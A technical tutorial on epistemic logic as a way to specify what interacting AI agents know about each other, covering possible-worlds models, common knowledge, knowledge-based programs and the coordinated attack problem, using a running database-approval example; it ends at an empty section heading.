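# Using epistemic logic to specify what interacting AI agents know about each other

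## Possible worlds and what it means for an agent to know

Epistemic logic is the formal study of what agents know, including what they know about each other's knowledge. An "agent" can be a person, a processor or a program. Epistemic logic adds an operator K to ordinary logic, so that it can express "A knows that the change has approval" as well as "the change has approval", with exact conditions for when each is true. Medieval philosophers discussed such sentences, but the modern subject began with G. H. von Wright in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) contributed the idea that most later work uses: an agent knows something when its information rules out every possibility in which that thing is false. Computer scientists took up this idea in the 1980s to reason about networks of processors.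 The classic book on their version is *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi.

Today, a protocol between AI agents is a set of rules for the messages they send, the tools they call and the records they share. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for tools, a call names a tool and its arguments, and a server returns the result. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has kept no session, so a server that needs to carry information over to the next call issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back. Agent2Agent (A2A) covers traffic between agents. One agent publishes a card listing what it can do, and others read the card and delegate tasks to it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). A2A does not describe what the other agent does inside its own process, as the Agentic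 AI Foundation notes in a walkthrough of the protocol. An agent therefore has to rely on the information that reaches it, which matters because many rules for agents depend on information. For example, an agent can reliably follow the rule "Make the change only if it has approval" only if it can find out about the approval.

Current protocols only partly help with this. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared 18 of them and found growing support for transport and message formats, but little for checking that two agents understand a request in the same way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified records of failed runs by cause and attributed 456 to communication or deliberation. In 98 of these, the agents worked from different interpretations of the task, and in 29, one agent held relevant information that never clearly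 reached the others. Epistemic logic most directly describes failures caused by missing information, which are a small share of the 456.

### A model with two worlds

In this example, agent A has learned whether a certain database change is approved, and p is the proposition that it is. Agent B can make the change but may do so only if p is true. A third agent, monitor M, sees part of the traffic between A and B. No agent has sent a message yet.

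Consider two possible worlds, u, in which p is true, and v, in which p is false. A can tell u from v because A has read the answer, which differs between them. B and M each have the same information in both worlds, so neither can tell them apart. A possible-worlds model, also called a Kripke model after the logician Saul Kripke, consists of a set of worlds, a list of the facts true in each, and, for every agent, a relation that links the worlds the agent cannot tell apart. This relation links every world to itself, since no agent can tell a world from itself. In a diagram, the worlds are drawn as boxes, and a line marked B joins two worlds if B cannot tell them apart.

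Agent i knows φ at world w (written K_i φ) if φ is true at every world i cannot tell apart from w. Suppose the change has approval, so u is the actual world. Four formulas then have the following truth values at u.

- **A knows p**, or K_A p. The only world A cannot distinguish from u is u itself, and p is true there. The formula is true.
- **B does not know p**, or ¬K_B p. B cannot distinguish u from v, and p is false at v. One such world is enough to defeat knowledge, so this formula is true as well, and the same goes for M.
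- **B knows that A knows whether p**, or K_B(K_A p ∨ K_A ¬p). Here the part in brackets has to hold at both u and v. At u, A knows p. At v, the only world A considers possible is v, where p is false, so A knows ¬p. The bracket holds either way and the formula is true.
- **A and B have distributed knowledge of p**, or D_AB p. If the two pooled their information, a world would stay possible only if neither could rule it out. A rules out v, which leaves u, and p is true there. The formula is true. B and M would gain nothing by pooling, so D_BM p is false.

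The third formula is easy to confuse with K_B K_A p, "B knows that A knows p", which is false because B cannot exclude v, where A does not know p. B knows that A has the answer but not what it is, so it makes sense for B to ask A.

It also holds simply because the model contains no world in which A has failed to check. To allow for that, we can add two worlds u′ and v′ that agree with u and v, respectively, about p. A cannot tell u′ and v′ apart, and B cannot tell them from u and v. Now the bracketed formula is false at u′, so B no longer knows that A knows whether p. Adding worlds that an agent considers possible can remove its knowledge of plain facts like p but never add to it, and here it also removes nested knowledge. The new worlds differ from the old ones only in what A knows. With a single agent such duplicates are usually unnecessary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points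 out that with several agents no fixed, finite number of worlds is enough to satisfy every formula about knowledge of knowledge that could be true somewhere.

### What a group knows

"The group G knows φ" can mean several things, which Halpern and Moses (1990) arranged in a hierarchy in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Each meaning has its own rule about which worlds to inspect.

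| Formula | Reading | True at w if φ is true at |
|---|---|---|
| D_G φ | G has distributed knowledge of φ | every world that no member of G can tell from w |
| K_i φ | agent i knows φ | every world that i cannot tell from w |
| E_G φ | everyone in G knows φ | every world that at least one member of G cannot tell from w |
| C_G φ | φ is common knowledge in G | every world reachable from w in any number of steps, where each step joins two worlds that some member of G cannot tell apart |

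A fact φ is common knowledge in a group G, written C_G φ, when Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on all hold, where Eφ means that everyone in G knows φ and E²φ means that everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows φ. Each level implies the one below it. Distributed knowledge is the weakest of these notions, and a group can have it even when no single member knows the fact.

A small extension of the example separates the levels. Let A send B a message if the change has approval and stay silent if it does not, over a channel that can lose messages. There are now three worlds:

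- w1, where p is true and the message arrived;
- w2, where p is true and the message got lost;
- w3, where p is false and A sent nothing.

A gets no receipt, so it cannot tell w1 from w2. B receives nothing in w2 or w3, so it cannot tell them apart. Each agent can distinguish the other pairs of worlds.

Suppose w1 is the actual world. A knows p because p is true at both w1 and w2. B knows p because the message arrived and B can rule out every other world. So E_AB p is true. B also knows that A knows p. But A does not know that B knows p, because A considers w2 possible, and at w2 B considers w3 possible. E² therefore fails, and so does common knowledge. The table shows the same result using the lines in the drawing, where A's line leads from w1 to w2 and B's line leads from w2 to w3, where p is false. Both agents know p, and B is entitled to go ahead, but any further rule that A act only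 once B knows about the approval would still be unmet.

An infinite conjunction is awkward to compute with, and there is a second definition that avoids it. Common knowledge satisfies the equation

C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ).

In words, φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. C_G φ appears on both sides, so to avoid circularity we read this as an equation whose unknown is the set of worlds where C_G φ holds. The empty set is always a solution, but it would mean that φ is never common knowledge, so the definition takes the largest solution, or greatest fixed point.

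We can find it by assuming that C_G φ holds at every world, removing the worlds where the right-hand side fails, and repeating with the smaller set until nothing changes. In the lost-message model, with φ = p, the first pass removes w2 and w3, because B does not know p at either, and leaves only w1. The second pass removes w1, because A cannot rule out w2 there and w2 has already been removed. The set is now empty, so p is not common knowledge at any world in the model.

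Halpern and Moses state that a fact that holds at every world of a model is common knowledge, however little the agents can observe. In the two-world model, "A knows whether p" is true at every world. Everyone therefore knows it at every world, the procedure strikes nothing out, and the fact is common knowledge among A, B and M. This matters when building a model, because any assumption that holds in all its worlds becomes common knowledge among the agents.

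The levels can also coincide. Processors whose knowledge depends only on the contents of a common memory have the same information at all times, so anything one of them knows is common knowledge. A record that several AI agents share doesn't necessarily give them the same information, because they read it at different moments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists stale reads and conflicting writes among the problems that shared artifacts introduce. If B may be looking at an older version than A, their information can differ, and the levels can differ again too.

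### Axioms for knowledge, and the one that belief lacks

The rule for K has consequences that hold in every model where "cannot tell apart" is an equivalence relation, meaning that it relates each world to itself, runs in both directions and carries over from one pair of worlds to the next. Logicians call the resulting system S5. In words, its axioms are:

- Truth: if an agent knows φ, then φ is true.
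- Closure: if an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then it knows ψ.
- Positive introspection: if an agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.
- Negative introspection: if an agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ.

Another rule is that agents know every valid formula. Together with closure, this implies that they know every logical consequence of what they know. This idealisation is called logical omniscience.

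Hintikka rejected negative introspection on the ground that the relation between possibilities is not symmetric. In his view, a situation in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to its present one, but the present one is not an alternative to that situation. Timothy Williamson has argued against positive introspection for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. These objections have less force for a processor when "cannot tell apart" just means "has the same information", because having the same information is an equivalence relation whether or not the axioms seem plausible. In the two-world model, B does not know p at u. It has the same information at v and does not know p there either, so B knows, in the sense of the definition, that it does not know p, though it may not be able to report this.

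The first axiom fails for belief because agents can believe things that are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hintikka and Fagin and his coauthors all treat this as the defining difference between knowledge and belief. Logicians usually replace the axiom with a weaker one, consistency, under which an agent never believes a contradiction. Together with the other three axioms, this gives a system called KD45.

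In a model of belief, the relation leads from each world to the worlds the agent considers possible, which need not include the actual one. Suppose that approval has been withdrawn, but B has read an old copy of the record and takes it to be current. The actual world is v, but B's belief relation leads from v only to u, so B falsely believes p. The old copy gives B the same information whether the approval stands or has lapsed, so B does not *know* p in either case. The possibility of error rules out knowledge in every world that looks the same to B, including those where B's belief is true.

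Combining the knowledge and belief operators in one specification requires care, because the assumptions about them can together imply that an agent never wrongly believes it knows something. This is a strong condition to impose on any agent. It follows from negative introspection for knowledge, consistency for belief, and the seemingly harmless principle that an agent believes whatever it knows, even though none of them includes it explicitly. If B does not know p, then by negative introspection it knows that it does not know p. It therefore believes that it does not know p, so by consistency it cannot believe that it knows p.

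### Runs and local states

The worlds so far have been snapshots, but a protocol unfolds over time. The same definitions carry over once a world is defined precisely. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, give a compact version of the standard definition. At each moment, the system consists of a state of the environment and a local state for each agent. The local state is everything the agent has available at that moment to base its next action on. A run is one complete history of the system, giving the environment's state and every agent's local state at each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a pair (r, m) of a run r and a time m. A system is the set of all runs that can happen.

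Points serve as the possible worlds. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if it has the same local state at both. Agent i knows φ at (r, m) if φ is true at every point of the system, in any run and at any time, where i has the same local state as at (r, m). This definition links knowledge to action because, under a deterministic protocol, an agent's local state determines what it does, so an agent with the same local state at two points must act the same way at both.

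In the running example, every local state includes a counter of rounds. At time 0 nobody has read or sent anything. In the first round A reads whether the change has approval, and in the second it sends B a message if it does. That gives three runs: in r1 the change has approval and the message arrives, in r2 it has approval and the message gets lost, and in r3 it has no approval. At time 0 each agent has the same local state in all three runs, so nobody knows whether p. At time 1 r1 and r2 are still identical, but A's local state is different in r3, which gives the two-world model again. At time 2 the three runs are the worlds w1, w2 and w3, provided that A's local state still holds what it read, which is a separate assumption about memory. What M knows at time 2 depends on what it observes. If it sees what A sends but not what B receives, then in r1 it knows p but doesn't know whether B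 knows p.

B needs the counter to tell that A has had time to look. Without it, B's local state at time 1 is the same as at time 0, when A had not yet read anything, so B cannot rule out that it is still time 0. "B knows that A knows whether p", which was true in the two-world model, is then false, even though the messages and the facts are the same.

Knowledge in this sense also depends on the whole set of runs, including those that never take place. If we add a run r4 in which the change has no approval, A misreads the record as showing approval, and the message arrives as in r1, then A's local state after reading is the same in r4 as in r1, and so is B's after receiving the message. So in r1 neither A nor B knows p, even though A read the record correctly and sent a true message, which B received. Halpern and Moses stress that an agent can know something in this sense without being aware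 of it or doing any computation to obtain it. Whoever specifies the set of runs therefore determines much of what the agents know, and leaving out r4 amounts to assuming that A never misreads the record.

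## Writing a knowledge requirement for an agent protocol

Requirements for agents are usually written in plain language that doesn't mention knowledge, such as "B makes the change only with approval," "A keeps the request open until B has the answer," or "M must not find out which changes have approval." To turn such a sentence into a formula, the specifier must decide what each agent observes, then what it remembers, and then what condition must hold. The first two decisions determine what the knowledge operator K means, so the same formula can be true under one choice of observations and memory and false under another.

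### Listing what each agent observes

In *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022) label each program variable with the set of agents that can observe it. Two states look the same to an agent if every variable it observes has the same value in both. The list below gives possible observers for each variable in the running example, where "sent" and "received" describe only the latest round.

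| Variable | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: the change has approval | no | no | no |
| read: the answer A got from the record | yes | no | no |
| sent: A sent a message | yes | no | yes |
| received: a message reached B | no | yes | no |

Agent A observes its reading of p, and no agent observes p directly. The reading matches p in every run only if the set of runs contains no misreadings. If p and the reading are separate variables, someone can add runs with misreadings later without changing the list of what each agent observes.

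For a language-model agent, the list covers whatever enters its context window, the text the model can use to produce its next output. This includes time stamps, error messages and the order in which results arrive. A value that the surrounding program holds but never passes to the model belongs on the list only if the program uses it to decide what the agent does.

### Choosing what each agent remembers

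*Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) defines three assumptions about memory. Here s₀, s₁, …, s_m are the states the system has gone through by time m, and O_i(s) is what agent i observes in state s.

| Assumption | Local state of agent i at time m |
|---|---|
| Current observation only | O_i(s_m) |
| Observation plus clock | (m, O_i(s_m)) |
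| Perfect recall | O_i(s₀), O_i(s₁), …, O_i(s_m) |

Suppose A's message reaches B at time 2, but B can make the change only at time 3, when "received" is back to "no". If B's local state contains only its current observation, it is the same as in a run without approval, so B does not know p. Adding a clock doesn't help, because B then knows it is time 3 but not whether a message came at time 2. With perfect recall, B knows p.

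A clock helps when agents learn from silence. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) describes four agents in a row, each with a number, where agent 1 has to print the largest. Agents pass a number towards agent 1 only if it is larger than any they have passed on before, and each step along the row takes one tick of the clock. Agent 1, whose own number is 75, receives 100 from its neighbour at time 1. If it knows the length of the row, then at time 3 it knows that 100 is the maximum, since any larger number would have arrived by then. To know this, agent 1 needs the clock and must also remember the 100.

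None of the three assumptions quite fits an agent with a limited context window. Perfect recall is accurate as long as the whole history fits in the window. Once old text drops out, the agent has only its most recent observations, an intermediate case that Belardinelli and colleagues call bounded recall. If the framework replaces old text with a summary, the agent still has whatever the summary preserved. Assuming a clock is reasonable only if the time or a shared step number appears in the context. A count of the agent's own turns is not enough, because other agents may have taken more or fewer steps.

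Whether an agent must know something or must not learn it can settle which memory assumption to use. If the set of runs stays the same, an agent with more memory can tell more points apart. K_i φ then stays true wherever it was true and may become true at more points, provided φ contains no knowledge operators. If B must know p, the cautious assumption is therefore that B has only its current observation. If M must *not* learn p, the cautious assumption is perfect recall. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) recommends perfect recall for security because security depends on the most that an agent could learn from its observations. A short context window is poor protection against leaks, since the agent may write things to a file and someone else may keep the log.

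Even if we assume that B has no memory, B still knows p at time 3 if the framework stores a note that approval arrived and puts it into every prompt, because the note is then an observed variable. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden call such additions history variables. Moses points out that remembering a single fact like this takes one bit, whereas perfect recall often requires a lot of storage.

### Writing the condition

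Each of the following formulas must hold at every point of the system. Here does_B(change) means that B is making the change, q₁ means that a reviewer has signed off, and q₂ means that the tests have passed. A knows q₁ and B knows q₂.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| B makes the change only if it knows that it has approval | does_B(change) → K_B p |
| A closes the request only if it knows that B knows | does_A(close) → K_A K_B p |
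| M does not find out whether the change has approval | ¬K_M p ∧ ¬K_M ¬p |
| A starts the procedure only if A and B jointly have enough information | does_A(start) → D_AB(q₁ ∧ q₂) |

In the lost-message model, A must not close the request even when the message has arrived. An acknowledgement from B would solve this. So would a channel that A knows to be reliable, since the formula does not mention acknowledgements.

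The requirement on M needs both halves. With ¬K_M p alone, M could still learn that a change *lacks* approval.

Distributed knowledge of the combined facts isn't enough for any one agent to act on them. If B may make the change only when both q₁ and q₂ hold, B has to know both, so A still has to send it information. The formula with D is useful before A sends anything, as a check that communication can succeed. Moses's four agents can work out the maximum by pooling their numbers if they know that the fourth agent is the last in the row. If none of them can rule out a fifth agent with a larger number, no messages among the four will let them determine the maximum.

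### Why a rule about facts is a rule about knowledge

The direct translation of "B makes the change only with approval" is does_B(change) → p, without any K. The version with K_B p looks stronger, but often it isn't. Moses calls a fact ψ a necessary condition for an action if the agent performs the action only at points where ψ is true. He calls an action conscious if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it, as it does under a deterministic protocol that lets the agent move at every step. His *Knowledge of Preconditions principle* is then:

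If ψ is a necessary condition for agent i to take a conscious action α, then K_i ψ (agent i knows ψ) is also a necessary condition for α.

To prove this, suppose that i performs α at some point without knowing ψ. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point where i has the same local state and ψ is false. Since the local state determines whether i performs α, i performs it there too, so ψ is not a necessary condition for performing α.

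In the other direction, K_B p implies p, so for a deterministic B, either both formulas hold or neither does. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their account. When its connection to the bank is down, it has to turn away Alice, even though she has plenty. The bank's rule is about balances, but to follow it, the machine must know that a customer has enough money before paying out. Similarly, when A's message gets lost, B must hold back even though the change has approval. No program for B can avoid this unless more information reaches B.

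Moses concludes that a designer must get the information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has it. A conventional program detects this with a simple test. A language model may overlook the approval even when it is in the model's context, which is a different failure from never receiving it.

The same principle requires nested knowledge when actions must happen in order. Suppose A may log the approval only if p holds, B may make the change only after A has logged it, and a release agent R may publish only after B has made the change. Then R must know that B knows that A knows p. Moses proves this for chains of any length, provided that every action is conscious, each agent remembers having acted, and p stays true once it is true. If someone can withdraw an approval, "the change is approved" fails the last condition, but "the change was approved at some time" meets it and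 may be all the rule needs. If the actions must be simultaneous, the agents need common knowledge of p.

### When the agent samples its action

Language models usually sample their output randomly, so an agent in the same local state may make the change in one run and not in another. The proof then fails at the step from one point to the other.

Most of the principle still holds for rules without exceptions. Suppose B's local state fixes the probability of making the change, and an independent random draw decides whether B makes it. If that probability is above zero in a local state where B does not know p, then in some run B is in that state, p is false and B makes the change, which breaks the rule. To follow the rule in every run, B must therefore have zero probability of making the change wherever it does not know p. This argument doesn't cover facts that the draw settles, such as "B is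 making the change". That fact is true whenever B makes the change, even though B's local state before the draw doesn't determine it.

A model that samples from its full output distribution gives every output a nonzero probability, so it cannot satisfy an exceptionless rule by itself. One solution is to add a guard, a symbolic component that permits or refuses what the model proposes. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) treats such a guard as a knowledge condition on the action. If the guard is deterministic and no action occurs without its permission, Moses's principle applies to the guard, so it is the guard that must know p.

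The other way out is to require only that the rule holds with high probability. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, studied what an agent must then believe when it acts. Let β be the probability of φ given the agent's local state, which serves as its degree of belief in φ. They proved that the average of β over the occasions when the agent performs α equals the probability that φ holds when it performs α. For an action that happens at most once in a run, the calculation is short, with ℓ standing for the agent's possible local states:

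P(φ | α) = Σ_ℓ P(ℓ | α) · P(φ | ℓ, α) = Σ_ℓ P(ℓ | α) · P(φ | ℓ).

The last sum is the average of β. The second equality assumes that, given the agent's local state, whether the agent acts is independent of φ. Randomness from an ordinary sampler satisfies this assumption, but it fails if the agent's choice also depends on something outside its local state.

One of their examples shows how an average can hide bad individual cases. Alice wants to fire together with Bob. She sends him two messages, each of which gets lost with probability 0.1, and he fires if at least one arrives. He also replies "yes" or "no" over the same channel, but Alice fires whatever he replies. When she fires, Bob fires too with probability 0.99, which satisfies a requirement of 0.95. But with probability 0.009, both her messages get lost and his "no" arrives, so she fires even though she is certain that he will not.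 Her belief that he will fire is 1 after a "yes" (probability 0.891), 0.99 if no reply arrives (probability 0.1) and 0 after a "no". Her average belief is therefore 0.891 + 0.099 + 0, or 0.99, as the theorem requires.

Zamir and Moses also show how common such cases can be. If φ holds with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent's belief in φ is at least 1 − ε. This is because the shortfall 1 − β averages ε², so it can exceed ε in at most a fraction ε of the cases. A rule that holds 99% of the time therefore guarantees only a belief of at least 90% on at least 90% of the occasions. To rule out actions like Alice's shot after a "no", the requirement has to set a minimum belief for each action. Under the independence assumption, a minimum belief of 0.95 for each action also guarantees that φ holds with probability at least 0.95 when the agent acts.

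### Programs that test knowledge

So far the formulas only restrict what an agent does. Knowledge can also appear in the program itself. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, define a knowledge-based program as a list of clauses of the form "if t and k, do a", where t is an ordinary test on the agent's variables and k is a test of what the agent knows. For the running example, it could be:

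- A: if K_A p and not K_A K_B p, send B the approval.
- B: if K_B p, make the change.

This program suits any channel. If messages can get lost and B never replies, A never learns that B knows, so A keeps sending. If A knows that every message arrives in the round it is sent, A sends one message and stops.

Nobody can run the program as written, because K_B p is not a variable that B can look up. An *implementation* is an ordinary program that replaces each knowledge test with a test on the agent's own variables. For K_B p, the replacement might be "the approval message has arrived". Each replacement must agree with the original knowledge test at every point of the system that the ordinary program generates. A test that is true only when B knows p is safe, but if it is sometimes false when B knows p, B waits unnecessarily.

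Finding an exact match by hand can be hard. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden studied an anonymous broadcast protocol in which messages can collide, and found situations, previously unnoticed as far as they knew, in which agents could detect collisions. Alpturer and colleagues separate the rules for what agents send and store from the rule that maps a local state to a decision. They found that agents in some published consensus protocols could have decided earlier with the information they already had. Huang and van der Meyden built a tool that constructs implementations automatically.

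A knowledge-based program may also have no implementation, or several that behave differently, because its definition is circular. To find the program's runs, we need to know which actions the agents take. Those actions depend on knowledge tests, which we can't evaluate without the set of runs (van der Meyden, *Knowledge-Based Programs*, lecture slides).

Two single-agent programs from Fagin and colleagues show what can go wrong. The agent's local state is just the value of a variable x, which starts at 0, and its only action is to set x to 1. Its local state doesn't change while x is 0, so if the agent ever sets x to 1, it must do so in the first round. The only possible runs are r₀, in which x stays 0, and r₁, in which the agent sets x to 1 in the first round. The possible systems are therefore {r₀}, {r₁} and {r₀, r₁}.

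The program *if you know x will never be 1, set x to 1* has no implementation, because no system of runs is consistent with it. Let r₀ be the run in which x never becomes 1, and r₁ the run in which the agent sets x to 1. If the system is {r₀}, the agent knows x will never be 1, so it should set x to 1, but in r₀ it doesn't. If the system is {r₁}, x does become 1, so the test is false and the agent should do nothing, but in r₁ it acts. If the system is {r₀, r₁}, the agent cannot tell at the start which run it is in, so the test is again false and r₁ should not be in the system.

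The program *if you know x will be 1 at some time, set x to 1* has two implementations with opposite behaviour. In {r₁}, the agent knows that x will be 1, so it sets x to 1. In {r₀}, x never becomes 1, so the test is false and the agent does nothing. In each system, the agent's behaviour produces the test result that calls for that behaviour. The pair {r₀, r₁} fails as before, because in r₁ the agent sets x to 1 without knowing that x will be 1.

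One source of trouble is that these programs refer to the future. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) describes another. Agents know less when more states are reachable, and what they know affects which states are reachable. Fagin and colleagues give a fairly natural example in which a robot moves along positions 0, 1, 2, ... and must stop at 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor can be off by one, and the robot sees only the current reading. The program is "if you know that you are at 2, 3 or 4, halt".

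One implementation halts the robot at reading 3, which can only occur at those three positions. This robot may drive past the target area without ever reading 3. Another implementation halts the robot at readings 3, 4 and 5. A reading of 5 could normally mean position 6, but this robot never gets that far, because every possible reading at position 4 makes it stop. So within its own set of runs, a robot that reads 5 knows it is in the target area. Both robots follow the program, but only the second is sure to halt.

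If the robot also has a clock, the program has just one implementation, the one that is sure to halt. Fagin and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions on the setting, a program has exactly one implementation if its tests don't refer to the future and all agents always know the time. We can then build the runs round by round, because evaluating a test at time m requires only the points at time m, which we already have. For AI agents, this is a reason to put a shared step number into every context and to test only present facts. Huang and van der Meyden note that with perfect recall, even a program without tests about the future may have no implementation with finite memory, and an agent with a limited context window could not run such a program.

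### When the list of observations is wrong

All of this depends on the list of observations, and a mistake in that list doesn't show up in the proof. Suppose that B looks up the approval with a tool, and the specification therefore lists p as something B observes. B's rule is to make the change if the tool returns "yes". In the model, B can tell approval from no approval, so does_B(change) → K_B p holds at every point. In the running system, the tool returns a copy that may be up to a minute old, so B can make the change after someone has withdrawn the approval.

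The proof was valid, but it applied to the wrong system, one with p on B's list instead of "copy". When the list is corrected, the formula fails because some points have copy = yes and p false. The author can then weaken the requirement to "the change had approval within the last minute", which B does know, or have the database check the approval at the moment of writing.

A secrecy requirement can wrongly appear to hold if the author lists too few of an agent's observations. Suppose the author leaves "sent" off M's list because A encrypts its messages. In the specification, M then observes nothing, all runs look the same to it, and ¬K_M p ∧ ¬K_M ¬p holds. In use, M sees the message being sent, even though it can't read it. A sends one only if the change has approval, so from time 2 an M that knows the time and remembers the traffic knows whether p. If A sends a message of the same length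 at the same time whether or not the change has approval, the requirement holds even with "sent" on M's list.

When an agent has to know something, its list should include only what is certain to reach it, because a list that is too long makes the agent appear to have required knowledge that it lacks. If the agent must not learn something, the list should include everything that might reach it, since omissions can hide knowledge it should not have. An agent subject to both kinds of requirement needs two lists and two separate checks.

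## When coordination requires common knowledge

B can follow its rule about approval as soon as one message reaches it. A joint action requires more knowledge, because each agent's action is right only if the other agent acts too. Suppose the database change alters the layout of a table, so A must switch the application to the new layout in the same round that B makes the change. If only one of them acts, the application stops working. Each should therefore act only if it knows that the other is acting. Whether they can gain this knowledge by exchanging messages depends on the channel.

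### The coordinated attack problem

The classic example of this difficulty is the story of two generals. Their divisions camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have made no plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip takes an hour, and a messenger may get lost or be captured. On this night, every messenger gets through. How long do the generals need to arrange an attack?

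Halpern and Moses, who credit the problem to Jim Gray (1978), explain why the two generals never manage to coordinate their attack. When General A's message "attack at dawn" arrives, A doesn't know that it has, so A can't risk attacking. General B can send back a confirmation, but then B doesn't know whether it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. If A confirms the confirmation, A again doesn't know whether the last message arrived.

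No protocol can lead to safe attacks. Suppose one did, and consider the attack that follows the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have arrived, because the generals don't attack without communicating. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. The other general would then attack too, because a correct protocol never lets one general attack alone. That attack would follow one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the original attack followed the fewest.

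### Why acting together requires common knowledge

Halpern and Moses derive this impossibility from two theorems, one about the attack and one about the communication channel. The first is that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, they have common knowledge that they are attacking.

To prove it, let ψ be "both generals are attacking", and assume that each general's local state determines what that general does. Under a correct protocol, ψ is a necessary condition for either general to attack. By Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle, a general who attacks therefore knows ψ, so ψ → Eψ holds at every point of the system. This means everyone knows that ψ implies Eψ, so anyone who knows ψ also knows Eψ. Repeating this step gives every higher level of knowledge, so ψ → Cψ.

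This proof about armies also applies to A and B if neither may ever act without the other acting in the same round.

The theorem about the channel covers systems in which communication is "not guaranteed": it is always possible that no further messages will arrive, and an agent who has received nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has either. In such a system, a fact can be common knowledge at time t only if it would also have been common knowledge at t had no messages arrived.

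The proof removes messages one at a time. When a fact is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is. So if any member has the same local state at two points, the fact is common knowledge at both or at neither. If B received the last message delivered before time t, A cannot tell whether it arrived, so there is another run, with fewer delivered messages, in which A has the same local state at time t. The fact is therefore common knowledge at time t in both runs or in neither. Repeating this step leads to a run in which no message arrived.

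If no messages arrive, the generals don't attack, so their attack cannot be common knowledge. The theorem about the channel then implies that the attack is never common knowledge, and the theorem about the action implies that they never attack. The proof of the channel theorem uses only the second part of the definition, that an agent who hears nothing cannot rule out that others heard nothing. This condition also holds when every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes, so unbounded delay rules out common knowledge just as message loss does.

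The approval therefore cannot become common knowledge between A and B over such a channel, because B can learn of it only from a message. They could agree to switch at 02:00 on a shared clock, since the time on that clock is common knowledge without any messages, but they would then switch whether or not the change has approval.

### What acknowledgements add

Suppose A sends B the approval, B acknowledges it, A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivered message adds one level of nested knowledge. In the table, each message is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

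| Message | Sender | New knowledge if it arrives | Chance that it and all earlier ones arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | K_B p | 0.90 |
| 2 | B | K_A K_B p | 0.81 |
| 3 | A | K_B K_A K_B p | 0.73 |
| 4 | B | K_A K_B K_A K_B p | 0.66 |
| 5 | A | K_B K_A K_B K_A K_B p | 0.59 |

If each message has a 0.9 chance of arriving, five in a row arrive with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Suppose A acts after receiving message 4 and sending message 5, and B acts after receiving message 5. Both then act with probability 0.59, A acts alone with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, and otherwise neither acts. Given that A acts, the chance that it acts alone is 0.1, the same as if A had sent one message and acted at once. The longer exchange lowers the probability of joint action from 0.9 to 0.59 without reducing this risk.

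Sending copies works better. If A sends five copies of the first message, at least one arrives with probability 0.99999. Acknowledgements are still useful when a rule requires a particular level of knowledge, as A's rule for closing the request does.

Some problems do need a specific number of levels. In the muddy children puzzle, k children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can tell if they are muddy. The children answer simultaneously. They all say no the first k − 1 times, and the muddy children say yes the k-th time. With two muddy children, for example, each sees one muddy forehead. When the other child can't answer the first time, each realises that the other must also see mud.

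With two muddy children, both already knew that someone was muddy, but neither knew that the other knew. With k muddy children, the group has k − 1 levels of "everyone knows" before the father speaks, and it needs k. His announcement gives them common knowledge, which is more than enough. Halpern and Moses point out that telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped.

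### Certain delivery, uncertain timing

Even a channel that never loses a message may not produce common knowledge if delivery times vary. Suppose every message takes between zero and one second to arrive, and A sends B the approval without saying when it sent it. A must wait one second to be sure that B has the message. B can't tell how long the message took, and it may have arrived instantly, so B must wait one second after receiving it to be sure that A knows B has it. The message may also have taken a full second, so A must wait two seconds after sending it to be sure that B's wait is over. Each further "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so the approval never becomes common knowledge. The same is true if the maximum delay is a nanosecond, except that the levels build up faster.

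Common knowledge is hard to achieve because it has to reach everyone at the same instant. When a fact becomes common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it has, so all their local states must change at that moment. Halpern and Moses prove that no fact becomes common knowledge during a run if there is even slight uncertainty about when agents start and how long messages take. They argue that this applies to every practical distributed system. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) observe in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that, by this standard, variations in internet latency prevent any new idea raised in a video meeting from being common knowledge when the meeting ends.

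A shared clock can give agents common knowledge that a message was sent. If A writes "sent at 10:00:00" in its message and delivery takes at most one second, then at 10:00:01 it is common knowledge that A sent it, because both agents know the time and the maximum delay.

### Weaker forms of common knowledge

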